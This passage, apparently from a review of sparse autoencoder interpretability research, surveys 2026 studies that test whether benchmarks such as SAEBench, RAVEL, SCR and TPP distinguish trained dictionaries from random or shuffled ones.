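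On MIB tests of how well a method finds where a model stores a fact, the mixtures did better than ordinary autoencoders in all eight comparisons. In finding where Gemma stores a city's continent, they scored 85.7%, against 71.7% for the autoencoders and 84.2% for distributed alignment search, which learns from labelled examples. On multiple-choice questions, distributed alignment search did much better than the mixtures, at 92.0% against 80.2%. The region centres alone were enough for continents, but the multiple-choice score fell to 39% without the directions inside the regions. In steering tests on Gemma, moving an activation towards a region's centre had about twice the median score of steering with autoencoder latents, although prompting and a supervised method still did better.

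Fel and colleagues object that a mixture describes a choice among regions, whereas their model needs a sum. If text can be in any of ten languages and mention any of seven days, a sum needs ten language units and one weekday block. A mixture needs up to 70 regions, one for each combination, which is the same growth that produced latents for "blue square". On their artificial data, the mixture recovered only 0.38 of each shape's variance. Keeping its learned subspaces but adding several together for each activation raised the score to 0.88, so the problem was the rule for combining the subspaces.

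That test assumes the additive model, and whether language models follow it is disputed. Region centres did find continents, which is some evidence that location in activation space matters by itself. Shafran and colleagues compared their mixtures with ordinary autoencoders and supervised methods, and Dalili and Mahdavi's main comparison was with ordinary and nested autoencoders, so these results don't show whether blocks or regions describe a language model better. A useful experiment would train both kinds of model on the same layer and test them on prompts that combine concepts seen only separately in training. A sum of blocks should generalize to the new combinations, while a mixture would have no region for them.

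## 2026: testing the tests

Researchers have compared most of these dictionaries using a handful of scores, such as how well a label predicts a latent's activity or how well a few latents detect a concept. These scores are proxies for whether the dictionary has found the features that the network represents, which nobody can measure directly in a language model. In 2026 several studies tested whether better dictionaries get better scores and whether a meaningless dictionary gets a bad one.

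### SAEBench

The most widely used collection of scores is SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues released in March 2025 and the website Neuronpedia hosts. It has eight measures:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts well when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated labelling | Whether a latent's label predicts which texts activate it |
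| Sparse probing | Whether one, two or five latents are enough to detect a known concept |
| Absorption | How much of a first-letter feature other latents have taken over from the main one |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city, such as its country, and leaves others, such as its language, alone |
| Unlearning | Whether forcing latents to negative values removes dangerous biology knowledge but spares other knowledge |
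| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and no other |

The RAVEL score is the average of two rates. If the swap changes the intended fact in 68% of cases and leaves the other facts unchanged in 74%, the score is 0.71.

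SAEBench scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, and the results differed by measure. Larger dictionaries had better labels and recovered more of the loss, but most designs, with nested dictionaries the main exception, did worse on absorption and SCR as the dictionaries grew. The best sparsity also depended on the measure. Latents were often more readable when few were active, while RAVEL and TPP scores were best with more than 400 active. SAEBench did not combine the measures into one score because any weights would be arbitrary.

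This disagreement is harmless if the measures capture different strengths of a dictionary, but it is a problem if some capture none. To find out, researchers have to test the measures on cases where the right answer is known.

### Good reconstruction, wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such a case in February 2026. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activations as sparse sums:

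$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{3200}b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 latents and 20 active at a time, so every design started with the correct number of latents and of active latents.

When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For one of them, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic version, some features occurred in one out of 16 samples and others in one out of 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Explained variance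 therefore did not distinguish the best dictionary from the worst.

Feature frequencies help explain how a dictionary can miss so many features and still reconstruct well. The designs mainly recovered the most common features, and the top 8% by frequency account for about 55% of all occurrences. A reconstruction score weights features by how often they occur, so it can be high even when the dictionary misses a rare but dangerous concept that a researcher is looking for.

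The ranking of the designs is less certain than the failure of the score. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in how they count active latents, so the gap between 99.9% and almost nothing is surprising and may partly reflect how training went. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, the larger synthetic benchmark with hierarchies, where TopK again came first and the nested design last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built SynthSAEBench, had found that the nested design recovered the benchmark's features best. Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their own toy data and measured recovery differently, which could explain the reversal.

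Every activation in such data is also constructed as a sum of single directions, which builds in an assumption about the form of the answer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. A design that fails under this favourable assumption is unlikely to do better in a real network, but one that passes could still fail on a network that represents the days of the week as points on a circle.

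### Dictionaries with random parts

Real models have no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores in another way. They trained autoencoders that could not fully learn their features, and checked whether the scores dropped. They did this in three ways:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent writes along a random direction that never changes, and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent reads along a random direction, and only its threshold and writing direction learn.
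- With a soft-frozen decoder, the writing directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

For BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, the average scores over three runs were:

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
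| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

On automated labelling, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, so the scores cannot be used to show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. They say they are criticizing how the field evaluates autoencoders, not autoencoders themselves.

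The baselines tested by Korznikov and colleagues did not fully match trained autoencoders. The headline comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each score, and no single baseline was close on all of them. Trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The researchers also considered the objection that groups of latents may represent concepts jointly, which single-latent tests would miss. They found that the trained dictionaries led the best baseline by only 3 to 8% when probes used five latents. But in five of the six settings that lead was larger than with one latent, which gives the objection some support.

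An edit that did nothing should score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it would never change the intended fact and never disturb the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is hardly better. In the two other settings, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama 3 8B, every dictionary, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The test evidently had little to measure there, so we can't infer anything about the dictionaries from their similar scores.

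The soft-frozen result is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent can be useful without reaching a feature exactly. Its direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough for a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to its starting direction. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Still, when they raised the minimum similarity between a latent's direction and its starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity with a perpendicular feature from 0.6 to about 0.3, the RAVEL score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and single-latent probing from 0.66 to 0.64. These scores therefore depend surprisingly little on whether the writing directions are right.

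*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes a related control, in which the language model is random and the autoencoder learns freely. Across many sizes of Pythia model, autoencoders for random networks often got labelling and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained networks. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a latent that fires on one word can have an accurate label. Two other measures, the stability scores of Gerasimov and colleagues and the sparse Jacobians of Farnik and colleagues, did distinguish trained networks from random ones.

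### Scoring one dictionary five times

Three months after Korznikov and colleagues' paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's evaluations. Chanin left out absorption, because it diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning, because it needs chat models. He added a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five.

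He began with noise. He scored one public autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B five times with different random seeds, so any spread came from the measurement alone. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two autoencoders scored once each is reliable at the 95% level only if it exceeds

$$|\Delta|^*=2.78\cdot\sqrt2\,s\approx3.93\,s$$

For the larger probing suite with five latents, this threshold was 0.008 on a score of 0.80. For the original suite with one latent, it was 0.035 on a score of 0.72. On that second test, the gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder and their best frozen one was 0.03, which is too small for two single measurements to resolve, so the apparent match may partly reflect the test's imprecision. TPP was much less precise. With 50 latents ablated, the autoencoder averaged 0.094 with a threshold of 0.083, so a second autoencoder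 scoring 0.02 could not have been reliably distinguished from it.

### Scores that fall during training

A sound measure should generally improve as an autoencoder trains. Chanin trained four autoencoders of two designs on 1.5 billion tokens each, saved 28 snapshots of each autoencoder, and scored every snapshot. When the tests ablated 500 latents, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training. SCR also fell for two of the four autoencoders at its standard setting of ten latents.

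He then tried to separate four variants of the nested design that differed only in the number of levels, training each from three random seeds. Researchers usually have to choose between variants this similar. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between variants that were clearly larger than chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the others were the larger probing suite with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. On several of the remaining measures, a different variant scored best with each seed, so someone who trained each variant once would have chosen by luck. The average rank correlation between measures was only 0.08 for these variants, compared with 0.44 for the autoencoders of different designs.

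### Checking scores against known features

Even a stable score may measure the wrong thing, so Chanin returned to SynthSAEBench, where the features are known. It has 128 trees of features, in which each parent has four children, a child occurs only when its parent does, and siblings never occur together. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, and compared their scores with how closely their directions matched those of the true features. He expected the autoencoders to learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. He used the rarer ones as a control, since a good score on a feature an autoencoder hadn't learned would be suspicious.

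The tasks imitated those of SAEBench. In the probing task, a classifier used a few latents to detect a given feature or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". Scores from probing with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true quality of the dictionary on single features, and close to zero on the control. The main weakness of probing was that scores reached a ceiling. With 16 latents, the classifiers were more than 99% accurate for nearly every autoencoder, although the autoencoders' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

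TPP at its standard setting had a correlation of −0.03 on the features that the dictionaries should contain and 0.42 on those they should lack. SCR did reasonably well at its standard setting, with a correlation of 0.65, but a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents ablated, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. This is probably because the test removes a fixed number of latents. If one latent holds all of a spurious attribute, the other 499 hold something else, and removing them does damage. SCR's correlation also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin varied the synthetic data, and he advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP.

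He found the larger probing suite the most reliable measure and attributes this to its many datasets and the way it tunes each classifier. However, he could not check automated labelling or RAVEL against known features, because artificial features have no text to label and no facts to edit. Most of the audit also uses only one language model and one family of synthetic data.

### Shuffled and random dictionaries

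Chanin also damaged a real autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B on purpose. In one copy he shuffled the writing directions among the latents, so that each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. In another he made the weights random and adjusted the threshold so that as many latents fired as in the original. The averages over three runs were:

| Score | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
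|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, original suite | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, larger suite | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated labelling | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The random weights scored lower than the original on every measure, so the suite can reject a wholly random dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines are a subtler case because half of each dictionary is still trained. Probing and automated labelling depend only on when a latent fires, so they cannot detect wrong writing directions. This is a serious gap because those directions determine the effect of steering a model with a latent or ablating it in a circuit.

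The random dictionary's scores also show that learning may account for little of a score. SAEBench's labelling test uses ten random texts and four that activate the latent, so a judge who always answered "no" would score about 0.71, slightly more than a judge using the random dictionary's labels. The trained autoencoder's 0.79 is therefore only modestly better than having no information.

The most trustworthy measure in the audit is thus insensitive to half of the dictionary, while SCR and TPP, which Chanin rejects, detect the shuffling. RAVEL comes closest to meeting both demands, since it had little noise and separated similar variants. But nobody can check it against known features, and Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that it works only in some layers.

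### Tasks that a random dictionary fails

Some tasks outside SAEBench separate learned directions from random ones more clearly. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Makelov and colleagues found that a dictionary with a frozen random decoder was much worse than trained ones at controlling a well-studied GPT-2 circuit that determines which of two names should complete a sentence.

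*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match corresponding items in areas such as formal mathematics and knowledge graphs. The researchers compared a trained autoencoder with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity, and gave rare latents more weight in both. They committed in advance to describing their method differently if the random dictionary scored within noise of the trained autoencoder on at least eight of 16 tests. The trained autoencoder did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random dictionary did worse than the model's raw activations on every test. This is stronger evidence than a high score, because the researchers had said beforehand what result would count against them.

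On artificial data, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested a trained autoencoder's directions as a starting point for a slower dictionary-learning method. Directions from a TopK autoencoder started with a match of 0.87 to the true features and reached 0.94 within five rounds of training. Random directions started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. The trained directions were therefore inexact but still a useful starting point.

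These controls take little work, and some researchers now include them routinely. Klotz and colleagues, for example, report scores for untrained autoencoders and randomly activated dictionaries alongside their results on images. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new design, with several seeds, and comparing the design with the baselines on each score separately.

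### Counting the latents that matter most

Averaging can also make scores misleading, as Zhang and Wang argue in the framework behind their labelling test, DAME. They start from the purpose of a dictionary, which is to supply atomic interpretable units that an explanation of the model's behaviour can credit. Words cannot serve as these units. If an explanation credits the word "Socrates" in a logical argument, the model could have been responding to the name, its position as the subject, or its capital letter.

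The requirement that units and concepts match one to one follows from this purpose, as do their other requirements. Existing scores average over latents, although a few latents can account for much of the activity. In the median autoencoder, the ten latents that fired most often made up 7.8% of the total activity on an input, and in some autoencoders more than 30%.

This is why DAME groups latents by dominance. The most dominant quarter still had slightly worse labels when the paper allowed longer labels, compared latents that fired equally often, and used other language models to write and judge the labels. The paper also trained 210 autoencoders on artificial data with known concepts, so no language model had to judge anything. The dominant latents were again less likely to fire within a single concept. The two designs that did not show the effect on real models may have had settings that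 left too many latents active.

Zhang and Wang found a clearer pattern for duplicates, which they define as latents whose writing directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, a dominant latent had 1.64 times as many duplicates as the average active latent. They explain that training allows duplicates because merging two latents lowers the sparsity penalty only if they fire on the same inputs. Latents that read along the same direction do, but latents that write along the same direction may not.

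They call this pattern feature sharding. A concept such as colour might be split among several latents, each firing only when colour comes up in a particular context. For example, the latent for "the" and the latent for words like "its" and "whose" fired together only seven times, though one fired 316 times and the other 57 times. In absorption, by contrast, the positions where one latent fires can largely contain the other's. Among pairs with similar writing directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, and in 15.3% one latent's positions largely contained the other's.

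The framework gives reasons for its requirements, but its tests have the same weaknesses as the older ones. It measures completeness by reconstruction, yet Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries missing more than nine tenths of the features still scored about 71% on reconstruction. Its test for duplicates would also favour a meaningless dictionary. Among 73,728 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the largest cosine similarity would be below 0.15, so a frozen random decoder would have no duplicates. The other requirements, above all the test of single meaning, would have to rule out such a dictionary, but Zhang and Wang's checks of DAME did not include dictionaries with frozen random parts.
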